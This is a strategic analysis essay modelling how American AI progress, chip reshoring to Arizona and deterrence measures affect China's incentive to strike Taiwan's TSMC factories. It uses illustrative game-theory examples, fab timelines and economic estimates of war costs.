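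Institutions could make it harder for a government to change course. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over the use of force. The details would matter. A 2014 bill required consultation on combat involving American troops that was expected to last more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-enabled first strike that involved no troops and was over in a day.

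Such measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced strict rules for AI-designed weapons, Chinese officials might conclude that the Pentagon was about to get them.

### Why partial reassurance may be enough

The measures look weakest when China is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it to dominate. Patell and Guest think real Chinese leaders would be less sure, and that a little reassurance from the United States might therefore be enough.

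The earlier example of V shows why. China loses 200 if it is dominated and 20 if it only comes second. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that American AI will be decisive and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it to dominate China. They therefore see a 40% chance of domination overall, so V is 92. At K = 20, China attacks if V is above 80. If Chinese leaders lowered their 80% estimate to just under two thirds, waiting would become China's best response.

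If China were certain that the AI would be decisive, reassurance would have to lower the chance of American abuse to below one third. Several imperfect measures might lower it from 80% to 65%, but lowering it to 30% would be much harder. China's doubts about American capabilities therefore make American promises more useful.

There is some reason to expect such doubts. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It also predicts that China will follow American AI projects closely, because their security is probably too weak to keep out Chinese spies. Better intelligence could help China verify that an American project is restrained, but it could also remove the doubts that made partial reassurance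 sufficient.

China might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the promise would only have to last until it did. An escrow that protected China for five years could be useful even if nobody believed it would last for fifty. But if the first country to reach superintelligence kept its lead forever, a five-year promise would only postpone the problem.

### Sharing the benefits

The United States could also make coming second less costly. Patell and Guest mention shared benefits such as progress against disease, which would give China something to gain from American AI. In Powell's model, sharing means giving the declining state part of what peace saves in later years. If that part is σ, the declining state fights when

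(*p* − δ*p*′)(1 − *d*) > 1 − δ + δσ*d*.

In the example where China's chance of winning falls to 30%, the left side is 0.184 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.18σ. Peace therefore becomes possible if China can count on at least 47% of the savings, so the United States would not have to give up all of them.

Sharing helps less if China's main fear is domination, because benefits such as cheaper medicine would not compensate it for losing its independence. With a 40% chance of domination, if shared benefits turned the loss of 20 from coming second into a gain of 20, V would fall from 92 to 68, and China would wait at K = 20. If the chance of domination were 80%, the same change would reduce V only from 164 to 156.

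The effect is stronger if an attack would end the sharing. In the 40% case, China's expected loss would then be 0.40 × 68 = 27.2 if it waited and 0.15 × 92 + 20 = 33.8 if it attacked. China would have a reason to protect American AI research rather than disrupt it, as long as it believed it would receive the benefits.

But a promise to share is also a promise about the future, and a dominant United States could break it. Delivering the benefits early, in forms that are hard to take back, would be more credible. For example, China could keep using the formula for a new medicine after relations broke down, whereas the United States could cut off rented computing power. Yet a benefit that China would keep even if it attacked does less to deter an attack. Amodei's objection also applies to benefits that strengthen Chinese AI, so medicines would be safer to share early than advanced chips or AI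 models.

A more drastic option is for neither country to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence also make the race self-defeating. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a country that is behind has reason to attack before the leader gets there. The United States can't consistently expect superintelligence to let it dominate China and also expect China not to feel threatened.

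If neither restraint nor sharing can be promised credibly, the United States can still make an attack less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, instead of relying on winning the race. The RAND report on preventive attack similarly favours dispersed and protected data centres. For chips, the equivalent is building fabs and packaging plants outside Taiwan. This would work even if Beijing did not trust American intentions, but Beijing could see the plants being built years before they were ready.

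## How the speed of reshoring changes the incentive to attack

Once enough chip plants were working outside Taiwan, an attack on TSMC would do little to slow American AI. Until then, Chinese leaders could see that an attack would achieve less every year. This might persuade them to leave TSMC alone, or to attack while it would still slow American AI significantly.

### The shrinking window

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that new American plants may tempt China to attack early. As TSMC's overseas fabs meet more of America's demand, losing access to Taiwan's chips would slow American AI less, so China has an incentive to attack while the disruption would still be severe. They think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

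Several political dates fall within the same few years. Xi has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, the Communist Party holds a congress late that year, and both Taiwan and the United States elect presidents in 2028. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect politics to matter more than AI in Beijing's decision, but they don't predict a war. They mention China's weak economy and doubts about its army as reasons for caution.

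The argument shows that attacking in 2027 would be better for China than attacking in 2031, but not that it would be better than never attacking.

### A game with two dates

Suppose the rival can strike now, later or never. A strike's benefit is proportional to the dependence share *s*, which starts at 1. If the leader depended completely on the chokepoint, a strike would lower the leader's chance of a decisive capability by 0.25, so the benefit is 0.25 × *s* × V. All the numbers here are illustrative.

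(Proportionality fits the earlier example of installed and new chips. Over three years, an attack changes the outcome for requirements between 800 − 700*s* and 800 units, a range 700*s* units wide.)

If the rival already knows that V is 100, striking now is worth −5 at K = 30 and 5 at K = 20, as in the basic model, while never striking is worth 0. Reshoring makes a later strike less useful, but that doesn't make striking now worthwhile at K = 30. At K = 20, the rival would want to strike even without reshoring, though reshoring might make it strike sooner.

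The result changes if the rival expects to learn more by waiting. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe Chinese leaders in roughly this position, since Beijing may currently think AGI is overhyped but could change its mind if American companies neared a breakthrough. Suppose V is 300 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, and the rival learns which only at the second date. V still averages 100, so at K = 20 striking now is still worth 5.

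If the rival waits and V turns out to be 0, it leaves TSMC alone and avoids a war that would gain it nothing. If V turns out to be 300 and *s* is still 1, a strike is worth 75 − 20 = 55. There is a one-third chance of this, so waiting is worth 55/3 ≈ 18.3, and the rival waits.

Now suppose new American plants will have cut *s* to 0.3 by the second date. Even if V is 300, a strike then would be worth only 0.25 × 0.3 × 300 − 20 = 2.5. Waiting is worth a third of that, or 0.83, while striking now is worth 5, so the rival strikes now. It would wait only if *s* at the second date were above 0.47, the level at which the two options are worth the same.

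At K = 30, the same reshoring has the opposite effect. Without it, the rival waits and then strikes if V is 300, for a net gain of 75 − 30 = 45. With *s* at 0.3, the benefit of a later strike is only 22.5, which is less than K, so the rival never strikes.

| Illustrative *s* at the second date | Value of waiting, K = 20 | Best response (striking now is worth 5) | Value of waiting, K = 30 | Best response (striking now is worth −5) |
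|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 | 15 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 |
| 0.6 | 8.3 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 | 5 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 |
| 0.45 | 4.6 | Strike now | 1.3 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Strike now | 0 | Never strike |

Cutting *s* from 1 to 0.3 raises the chance of an attack from 1/3 to 1 at K = 20, but lowers it from 1/3 to 0 at K = 30.

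### Why the effect runs both ways

Reshoring makes a later strike less valuable but does not change the value of striking now. A rival that has been waiting for information loses its reason to wait. It then has to choose between striking now and never striking, and in this example it prefers striking now only if K is below 25.

Someone who may have to move to a colder city, and will find out next month, sees a heavy coat on sale. If the sale lasts all winter, it makes sense to wait. If it ends on Saturday, they will buy the coat now if it is cheap enough to justify the risk of not needing it, and otherwise go without.

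The lower K is, the less reshoring it takes to make the rival strike early. For K below 25, the rival switches to an early strike at *s* = 1 − 2K/75. At K = 10 the threshold is 0.73, so even a fairly modest shift of production would lead to an early strike. Reshoring could also lower K by weakening the silicon shield.

Fast progress in AI also makes waiting less attractive, because the leader might get its decisive capability before the second date. At K = 20 and *s* = 0.6, waiting is worth 8.3. If the rival saw a 40% chance that it would be too late to strike by then, waiting would be worth only 5, the same as striking now. With no reshoring, that chance would have to be 73% for waiting to be worth no more than striking now. So a pace of reshoring that is safe when AI improves slowly may not be safe when progress is fast.

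The incentive to attack depends on how far the balance will have shifted by the time the rival can act again, as in Powell's condition for war. With reshoring, that shift depends on how fast companies can build plants.

### What TSMC makes in Arizona

TSMC's first American fab for advanced chips, in Phoenix, has made chips in volume on a 4-nanometre process since late 2024. Apple alone expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Phone chips are far smaller than AI processors, so that number is not much of a guide to how many AI processors the fab could make. But the fab has also made wafers for Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia's AI processors, since October 2025.

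TSMC's second Arizona fab will use a 3-nanometre process. The company had planned to start production there in 2028 but moved the date up because American customers urged it to, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) gives the third quarter of 2027 as the current target.

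The third fab will make 2-nanometre chips and a more advanced version that TSMC calls A16. The company's target is the end of the decade, but 周 reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* ("Four Highlights of TSMC's Earnings Call") that the fab could contribute as early as 2028. Chen reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that TSMC plans to move equipment in from September 2027, which makes the earlier date seem possible.

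| TSMC in Arizona, December 2026 | Process | Stage | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4 nm | Operating | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, equipment going in | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2 nm and A16 | Under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Fourth fab | 2 nm family | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth fab | Not announced | Groundbreaking on December 4, 2026 | No date |
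| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | By 2029 |

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in Arizona, enough for 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre. It added the latest $100 billion in July 2026. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said there was no firm schedule for spending that money because the pace would depend on the market and customers' needs.

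Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. At that pace, the fifth fab would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. The first fab took more than four years to go from announcement to volume production.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

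Production by other companies in the United States would also lower *s*. Samsung's new site in Taylor, Texas, has Tesla as its first major customer. Intel is expanding in Arizona and may build a $100 billion campus in Ohio. Jacobs reports that the US government took a 10% stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in promised subsidies, partly to keep an American maker of advanced chips in business in case supply from Taiwan was cut off.

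Elon Musk plans a Texas chip complex called Terafab, with a first test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) notes that Musk considers these dates very uncertain. TSMC may take part, but Musk and TSMC's Wei each say their own company would have to run the fab. TSMC is also considering building its own $22.6 billion fab in Texas.

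New competitors will struggle to take TSMC's customers quickly. Wei told analysts in July that choosing a manufacturing process, testing designs on it and reaching volume production takes about five years. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ben Thompson, who would like TSMC to have more competition, broadly agrees. A company that signed with Samsung or Intel at the end of 2026 might not get chips in large volumes until about 2031.

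### Packaging and the rest of the supply chain

New fabs alone would do little to lower *s* as long as Arizona's wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging, because the step with the least capacity limits the supply of finished chips. If the United States could make 30% of its AI wafers at home but package only 5% of its AI chips outside Taiwan, *s* would be 95%, not 70%.

TSMC plans to start CoWoS packaging in Arizona by 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠* ("TSMC Reveals 2029 Opening for Arizona Packaging Plant"). The American company Amkor aims to open a packaging plant there earlier, in early 2028. But Amkor plans to help only with the final stage of CoWoS, which attaches the assembled chips to a base. TSMC would still handle the harder stage, which joins the processor to its memory. Amkor's plant alone might therefore not end American AI's dependence on Taiwan.

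Packaging is scarce even in peacetime. Wei said in July that a shortage of packaging capacity at TSMC was limiting its customers' growth, and he welcomed EMIB, Intel's competing method. EMIB could become an alternative to CoWoS before TSMC's Arizona plant opens if Intel did the work outside Taiwan and customers redesigned their chips for it.

The servers also depend on Taiwan. Hsiao writes in her Council on Foreign Relations article that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 suppliers there, and that AMD's competing Helios system depends on several Taiwanese companies. Taiwan's government wants to raise billions of dollars for industrial parks in the United States where such suppliers could work, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. Circuit boards and server assembly are probably easier to move than chipmaking, but a missing board can stop a server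 from working, just as a missing processor can.

Because the scarcest step sets the limit, *s* could stay close to 1 for several years and then drop quickly when the packaging plants open. This pattern is the most likely to make a rival hurry, because the leader would be much less vulnerable soon after the plants open.

### Official targets and independent forecasts

American officials have set much more ambitious targets than TSMC's schedule supports. Trump expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029. Howard Lutnick wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip production to the United States. He has also told companies to buy half their chips from American fabs or pay a 100% tariff on imports that don't comply.

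Jacobs's forecast is much lower. American projects raise the country's capacity by about half by 2030 but leave it with only about 10% of world output. The forecast covers all kinds of chips and does not include TSMC's July 2026 promise, so the American share of AI chips could be higher. But most fabs that start construction after 2026 would add little by 2030.

David Feith, a former White House security official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that Americans were often too optimistic, and he rejected a rumour that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months (Fan, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, 2026). Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, thinks the United States is unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

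TSMC's construction plans support Kung. The company is developing nearly 20 fabs and packaging plants, 13 in Taiwan and five or six overseas. If they were all the same size, Taiwan would get about 70% of the new capacity. Taiwan already has over 90% of leading-edge production, so TSMC's own *s* would be between 0.7 and 0.9 once these plants were running. Samsung and Intel could lower the overall figure, but probably not by much this decade.

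In the two-date example, this pace is too slow to cause an early strike at K = 20, where the switch comes at 0.47, or to prevent a later strike if V turns out to be high. But at K = 10, where the switch comes at 0.73, the bottom of the range is already below it. The window that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe would therefore be most dangerous if Chinese leaders expected to lose little by attacking.

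If Chinese planners believed Trump's target instead, they would expect *s* to be about 0.5 by 2029, very close to the switch at K = 20. An exaggerated forecast can tempt a rival to strike early without giving the leader any more chips. But Chinese planners can follow the construction themselves, and they may give more weight to when the equipment arrives than to what a president says.

Hsiao thinks even real progress may come too late, because labour and water shortages limit how fast the plants can grow while AI keeps improving quickly. If the AI race reaches a decisive stage before 2029, China will decide whether to attack while the United States still depends on Taiwan for chip packaging.

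### Taiwan's newest processes stay at home

After TSMC announced an extra $100 billion investment in Arizona, Taiwan's cabinet promised to work to keep the company's most advanced processes on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

Taiwan's N-1 rule used to let TSMC use a process overseas once it was at least one generation behind the company's best. Under a stricter N-2 rule, the process would have to be two generations behind. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export ban* reports that the stricter rule could mean a delay of two or even four years, depending on how officials count generations. An amended law also lets the government reject or cancel foreign investments that would harm national security or the economy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan's government strengthens 'silicon shield'*.

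TSMC would probably keep its newest processes in Taiwan for a while even without these rules. Wei says a new process has to be run close to the company's researchers while output is increasing. The 2-nanometre process went into volume production in Taiwan at the end of 2025, and its successor, A14, should follow in 2028. AMD has said it will make A14 chips in Arizona, but TSMC has not given a date for production there.

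The rules matter less for AI than they might seem to. Arizona's 4-nanometre fab can already make Blackwell wafers, and Wei named AI and other high-performance computing as the main reason for adding 3-nanometre capacity. If the United States lost Taiwan's chip supply in 2029, it would have to use older processes, which would mean slower chips or higher electricity bills, but that would be far better than getting almost no chips. Wafer volume and packaging are probably more urgent problems than process generation.

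In the two-date game, the policy keeps *s* higher at the second date. If K is 20, this could prevent an early strike by leaving the rival a reason to wait. If K is 30, it could allow a later strike that faster reshoring would have prevented. Taiwan's government can't tell which effect the policy will have without knowing K.

### Making the transition safer

The United States could avoid an early strike by reshoring slowly enough to keep *s* above the switch, but at K = 20 this would leave a one-third chance of an attack later. It would be better to make striking now unattractive before the rival can foresee a much lower *s*. In the example, several quite small changes would do this.

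| Illustrative change at K = 20, with *s* due to fall to 0.3 | Striking now | Waiting | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.83 | Strike now |
| Present *s* is 0.75 instead of 1 | −1.25 | 0.83 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 |
| Chance that V is 300 falls from a third to a quarter | −1.25 | 0.63 | Wait, strike later if V is 300 |
| K rises to 26 | −1 | 0 | Never strike |

Packaging is the scarcest step, so building packaging capacity should come before another Arizona fab because it would lower present dependence on Taiwan sooner. Feith also wants companies to move production of circuit boards and older kinds of chips, and he warns that factory permits and labour restrictions are slowing Taiwanese investors. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. It has told Texas officials that a property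 tax break would be a deciding factor in whether it builds there.

Companies may not pay for a safer chip supply themselves. Thompson argues in Stratechery that it's hard to sell them insurance against a war that may never happen. He thinks the shortage of TSMC's chips is more likely to push them towards Samsung and Intel, because it costs them revenue every year. The supply would then become safer as a side effect. Wei said in October 2026 that demand still far exceeded TSMC's supply, according to Boston 25 News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US*, so the commercial pressure Thompson describes is still strong.

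**Stockpiles** would also lower present dependence, but finished AI processors are poorly suited to storage. In the earlier example of installed and new chips, matching the effect of cutting *s* from 1 to 0.75 would take a reserve of 175 units, while all the leader's data centres together held only 100 at the start. The stored chips would sit idle and age while companies are short of them. Spare parts, chemicals and gases are probably more practical to store, since they could keep the Arizona fabs running after an attack. TSMC already keeps safety stocks of specialty chemicals and gases.

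Fabs in allied countries can replace some Taiwanese production without waiting for American permits and workers. In March 2026 Taiwan's government approved 3-nanometre production at TSMC's second Japanese fab, with 15,000 wafers a month planned from 2028 (Tseng and Shih, *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab*, 2026). TSMC had originally planned to make much less advanced chips there. Japan could be drawn into a war over Taiwan, so the fab would help most after a limited strike confined to the island. Its wafers would still need packaging.

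Stronger defences in Taiwan would help whether reshoring is fast or slow. They could raise K by increasing the attacker's losses, and could also make an attack less likely to succeed. In the example, the rival no longer strikes early once K is above 25. If K stays at 26 and *s* falls to 0.3, it does not strike later either. Feith thinks Taiwan is spending too little on drones and other weapons suited to a smaller force, and that the United States is investing too little in new plants. The defences are more urgent because they have to be ready before the packaging plants open.

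## Deterrence: what could make an attack too costly

In the basic model, slowing American AI is worth 25 to the rival, so it waits if K, the expected net cost of attacking, is above 25. K includes the disruption to China's own economy (W) and its loss of Taiwanese chips (L), both of which would happen in a war even if every other government stood by. K also includes retaliation (R), but another government would have to choose to retaliate, probably at great risk, after the factories had already been destroyed.

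Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, notes that a threat's power to deter depends on its severity and its credibility, meaning how likely someone is to carry it out. Suppose, for illustration, that retaliation would do China 60 units of harm and its leaders see a 25% chance of it, so R is 15. With W at 12, L at 8 and the political gain G at 15, K is 20 and the rival attacks. If Chinese leaders saw a chance of retaliation above one third, K would pass 25 and the rival would wait. But a more severe threat might deter less if it were less credible. If retaliation would do 120 units of harm but was so dangerous that Chinese leaders saw only a 10% chance of it, R would fall to 12 and K to 17.

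### The two claims inside the silicon shield

The older claim is that other countries would defend Taiwan to protect their own chip supply. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) describes the original comparison with Kuwait's oil, which was important enough that the United States would step in to protect it. The newer claim is that an attack would hurt China itself. The Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* (2022) put TSMC's share of the chips needed by China's consumer electronics industry at 70%.

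Export controls weaken the claim that China would hurt itself by attacking, because they have already reduced L. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) draws on Dale Copeland's theory that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue. So even the chips that China can still buy may do little to restrain it. If Chinese leaders saw a 50% chance that Washington would soon cut off those chips anyway, L would fall from 8 to 4 in the example, and K from 20 to 16.

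Pham and Scholten recommend narrow controls with expiry dates and clear conditions for lifting them. They concede that their argument assumes the danger of war is spread over many years. Someone who expects the AI race to be decisive before 2030 could reasonably prefer the technological lead that broad controls bring now.

Reshoring weakens the claim that others would defend Taiwan. Pham and Scholten argue that the United States will be less willing to fight for Taiwan's factories once it can make enough chips at home. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) worries instead that TSMC's investment in Arizona will give Americans a larger economic interest in protecting Taiwan and drag them into a war. Goldstein may be right for the next few years, while the Arizona plants still need Taiwanese packaging. After that, Pham and Scholten's argument seems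 stronger.

Even without reshoring, the United States would have less reason to intervene once China had destroyed the factories, because it could no longer save them. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States would lose 60 by intervening, that saving the factories is worth 40 to it, and that keeping Taiwan out of Chinese hands and reassuring allies is worth 30. While the factories are standing, intervention is worth 40 + 30 − 60 = 10. Once they are gone, it is worth 30 − 60 = −30, and the United States stays out. A rival that could do without the chips might therefore make American intervention less likely by destroying the factories at the start.

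### How much a war would cost

Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled chip shortages, lost trade and the reaction of financial markets. In its war scenario, the United States and China stop all trade with each other. The fighting lasts a year, but neither country attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. World GDP falls by 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion, in the first year, a bigger shock than the pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis. In its blockade scenario, Taiwan's chips stop leaving the island for a year, and the United States and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods.

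Other estimates of the economic damage differ considerably. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022) cites a 2016 RAND study that estimated a year of severe war would reduce China's GDP by 25% to 35%. Jacobs describes a 2022 industry report that forecast an 11% fall in American output if Taiwanese chips stopped arriving.

| Estimated loss of GDP | China | United States | World | Taiwan |
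|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, first year (Bloomberg Economics) | 11% | 6.6% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Blockade, first year (Bloomberg Economics) | 8.9% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 12.5% |
| Higher tensions, first year (Bloomberg Economics) | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | – |
| One year of severe war (RAND, 2016) | 25–35% | 5–10% | – | – |
| No Taiwanese chips (industry report, 2022) | – | 11% | – | – |

The industry report's figure for the United States is more than three times Bloomberg's for a blockade. Bloomberg's blockade figure for the world works out to nearly $6 trillion, while Rhodium Group, a research firm, put the economic activity at risk at well over $2 trillion before any international response. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* calls such estimates inherently speculative, partly because crucial data on chip supply chains are not public. Bloomberg's figures may be too low because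 they leave out a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than its model implies. Bloomberg estimates that a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP if every industry that uses chips stopped production.

China loses a larger share of its GDP than the United States in every scenario that covers both, which supports the claim that an attack would hurt China. But chips account for only part of the harm. In Bloomberg's war scenario, China keeps its older chips for its own factories instead of exporting them, and those factories end up 30% short. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75%.

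None of these estimates covers a missile strike on the factories without an invasion or a blockade. Shipping and trade might recover quickly after such a strike, so W could be much smaller than in a war, but the chip shortage could last for years.

W is the most credible part of K, whatever its size. CSIS's *Scared Strait* sums this up as "the conflict is the sanction": China would suffer severe harm even if the major economies never agreed on sanctions, and at first the reaction of financial markets would have a far larger effect than financial sanctions.

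Chinese leaders might still accept that damage. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Greitens, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines what a failed attack would do to China. In its major-war scenario, China withdraws after about 100,000 Chinese losses, with severe damage to its economy, armed forces and social stability. Yet the report warns that Xi might attack anyway if he thought holding back would be worse for him personally. USIP's *Costly Conflict* notes that it is unclear how much damage he would accept. An 11% fall in GDP would ordinarily be a catastrophe, but a government that expected American AI to end its independence might accept it.

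### Threatening to destroy the factories

McKinney and Harris (2021), in *Broken Nest*, proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. This was meant to raise K without threatening a war between great powers. Sweden had made a similar threat about its iron ore mines to deter Nazi Germany during the Second World War. McKinney and Harris suggested this approach because they thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 hours to respond.

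It would be hard to convince China that Taiwan would destroy TSMC's factories. Once an invasion began, Taiwan's leaders might prefer to save them, since they would provide jobs under any government. McKinney and Harris suggested a mechanism that would destroy the factories automatically, so that the leaders could not choose to save them. They also suggested plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that Washington could make captured factories useless to China simply by forbidding companies to supply or repair them. It also argues that talk of destroying the factories helps Chinese propagandists present the United States as willing to sacrifice Taiwan, and could weaken Taiwanese people's will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that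 Taiwan's armed forces would need chips for their own missiles, and it prefers a chip embargo.

McKinney replied in 2024 that Chinese engineers would probably find a way to run the factories eventually, since they had already achieved more with older chipmaking machines than many people expected. The Council on Foreign Relations had also raised Hsiao's objection that China wanted Taiwan long before chips mattered. McKinney answers that the prospect of losing the factories now helps deter China from invading.

 

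Suppose working factories would be worth 40 to China and its leaders see a 10% chance of getting them running. That expected gain of 4 is part of G, and a believable threat to destroy the factories would remove it, raising K by 4. If the Council on Foreign Relations is right that the chance is close to zero, the threat adds almost nothing. McKinney accepts that it improves deterrence only marginally.

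Both sides assume that China would want the factories intact. If China's aim were instead to deny chips to American AI companies, Taiwan's threat to destroy the factories wouldn't deter an attack, because destroying them would serve that aim.

An automatic mechanism could even help such a rival. China might set it off with a feint that looked like an invasion, which would harm China far less than attacking the factories would, and then blame Taiwan for the destruction. McKinney and Harris also wanted to rely less on American forces in the region once the other punishments were credible. That might lower R, and if China wanted the factories gone, the threat to destroy them would do nothing to offset the drop.

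A remote shut-off is less drastic. McKinney cites a May 2024 Bloomberg report that ASML could disable its EUV machines remotely, and considers this a cleaner option with less risk of an accident. Involving a Dutch company and the Dutch government also makes the threat more believable. If the owners could later switch the machines back on, the shut-off would be much less useful to a rival that wanted to stop production for good. But McKinney argues that the loss must be permanent to deter China from seizing the factories, and a permanent loss is what a rival trying to end production would want.

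### Which threats would still be worth carrying out

**Sanctions** would be expensive for everyone. Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post that full sanctions by the G7 countries would cost the world economy $3 trillion, according to the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group, and that Western governments would struggle to coordinate them. If a long war had already stopped most trade, sanctions would add little to Western governments' losses, so imposing them could well be rational. But after a brief missile strike that left trade running, they would have to choose to give up that trade during a chip shortage.

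A threat to cut off tools, parts and software for China's own chip plants is more credible. The United States would have more reason to do this after losing TSMC, because it would need to stop China from catching up. But it would need help from Dutch, German and Japanese suppliers, and Pham and Scholten warn that American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe. Existing controls also already block some of these supplies, which leaves less to threaten.

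Brookings (2022) favours deterrence by punishment partly because, if it fails, the United States is not committed to an immediate war and can still decide to fight later. That flexibility is useful to an American president, but it also gives Chinese leaders reason to hope that the president will decide not to fight.

**Retaliation against China's chip plants** would harm China and also reduce the benefit of attacking. McKinney and Harris suggested that Taiwan should threaten those plants. In the earlier example of installed and new chips, an attack changed the outcome if the capability required between 170 and 800 units of computing power. If retaliation extended the time China needed to catch up from three years to five, the leader would have 410 units by then, and the range would shrink to between 410 and 800. Assuming every requirement in the original range is equally likely, the benefit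 of attacking would fall from 25 to about 15, too little to justify an attack with a K of 20.

Carrying out this threat could therefore help the United States even with TSMC gone. But it would mean attacking the territory of a nuclear power, and withholding tools and parts would cause some of the same delay with much less danger. Taiwan would also have reason to hesitate if China had struck only the factories, because retaliation could provoke an invasion.

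**Retaliation against Chinese data centres** is harder to justify. If each side began destroying the other's data centres, the United States would have about seven times as much computing power to lose as China, and no TSMC to make replacement chips. It would do better to protect its installed chips, which would be its main remaining advantage, and to stop Chinese customers from renting computing power abroad.

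**American military intervention** makes more sense against an invasion than against a strike on the factories. Bloomberg Economics notes that allies from Seoul to Canberra would take note if Washington backed down, and that Taiwan anchors a chain of islands that limits China's military reach. Both reasons to defend the island would remain if it lost its chip industry. After a strike with no invasion, American forces could punish China or guard against a further attack, but they would have no landing to defeat and could not restore the factories.

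American statements leave plenty of doubt about whether the United States would defend Taiwan even against an invasion. Trump suggested in the 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defence, and has since returned to "strategic ambiguity", the traditional US policy of not saying either way. Strategic Analysis' *What a Taiwan war would mean* contrasts two appearances by Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon. In 2025 he promised to "fight and win" if deterrence failed. A year later he did not bring up Taiwan on stage, and when asked about a proposed $14 billion arms sale to the island, he said the decision was the president's.

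**Japanese intervention** may depend on how China attacks. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that an attack on Taiwan could be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. In such a situation, The Straits Times explains, a 2015 law permits Japan to use its armed forces but does not require it to. Bloomberg Economics thinks an invasion could begin with strikes on American bases in the region, which might bring Japan into the war. A strike confined to TSMC would give Tokyo a harder decision, because Japan would already be suffering from the chip shortage and fighting would not end it.

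### Do chips justify a war?

McCallion, writing for Defense Priorities in 2022, argued that the United States should not fight China over chips because a war would cost far more than losing Taiwan's supply. Accepting a war to avoid a chip shortage would be, in a phrase McCallion borrowed from Bismarck, "committing suicide for fear of death." Bloomberg's later estimates also put the cost of a war higher, at 6.6% of US GDP compared with 3.2% for a blockade.

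GDP may understate what the chips are worth. If American leaders thought a decisive AI capability was within reach, they might accept a much larger economic loss to protect the factories, so the belief that could lead China to attack could also make the United States more willing to defend TSMC. But that belief gives the United States a reason to prevent the factories' destruction or break a blockade, not to fight once they are gone. McCallion's argument is therefore strongest after the factories have been destroyed, which is the outcome a rival seeking denial would want.

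McCallion also doubts that chips deter China. If losing them would be enough to stop an attack, China can wait until it is self-sufficient. If China is prepared to fight the United States, losing chips adds little to the losses it already accepts. But McCallion treats each loss separately, while the decision depends on the total. As in the basic model, even a small change in L can tip a close decision.

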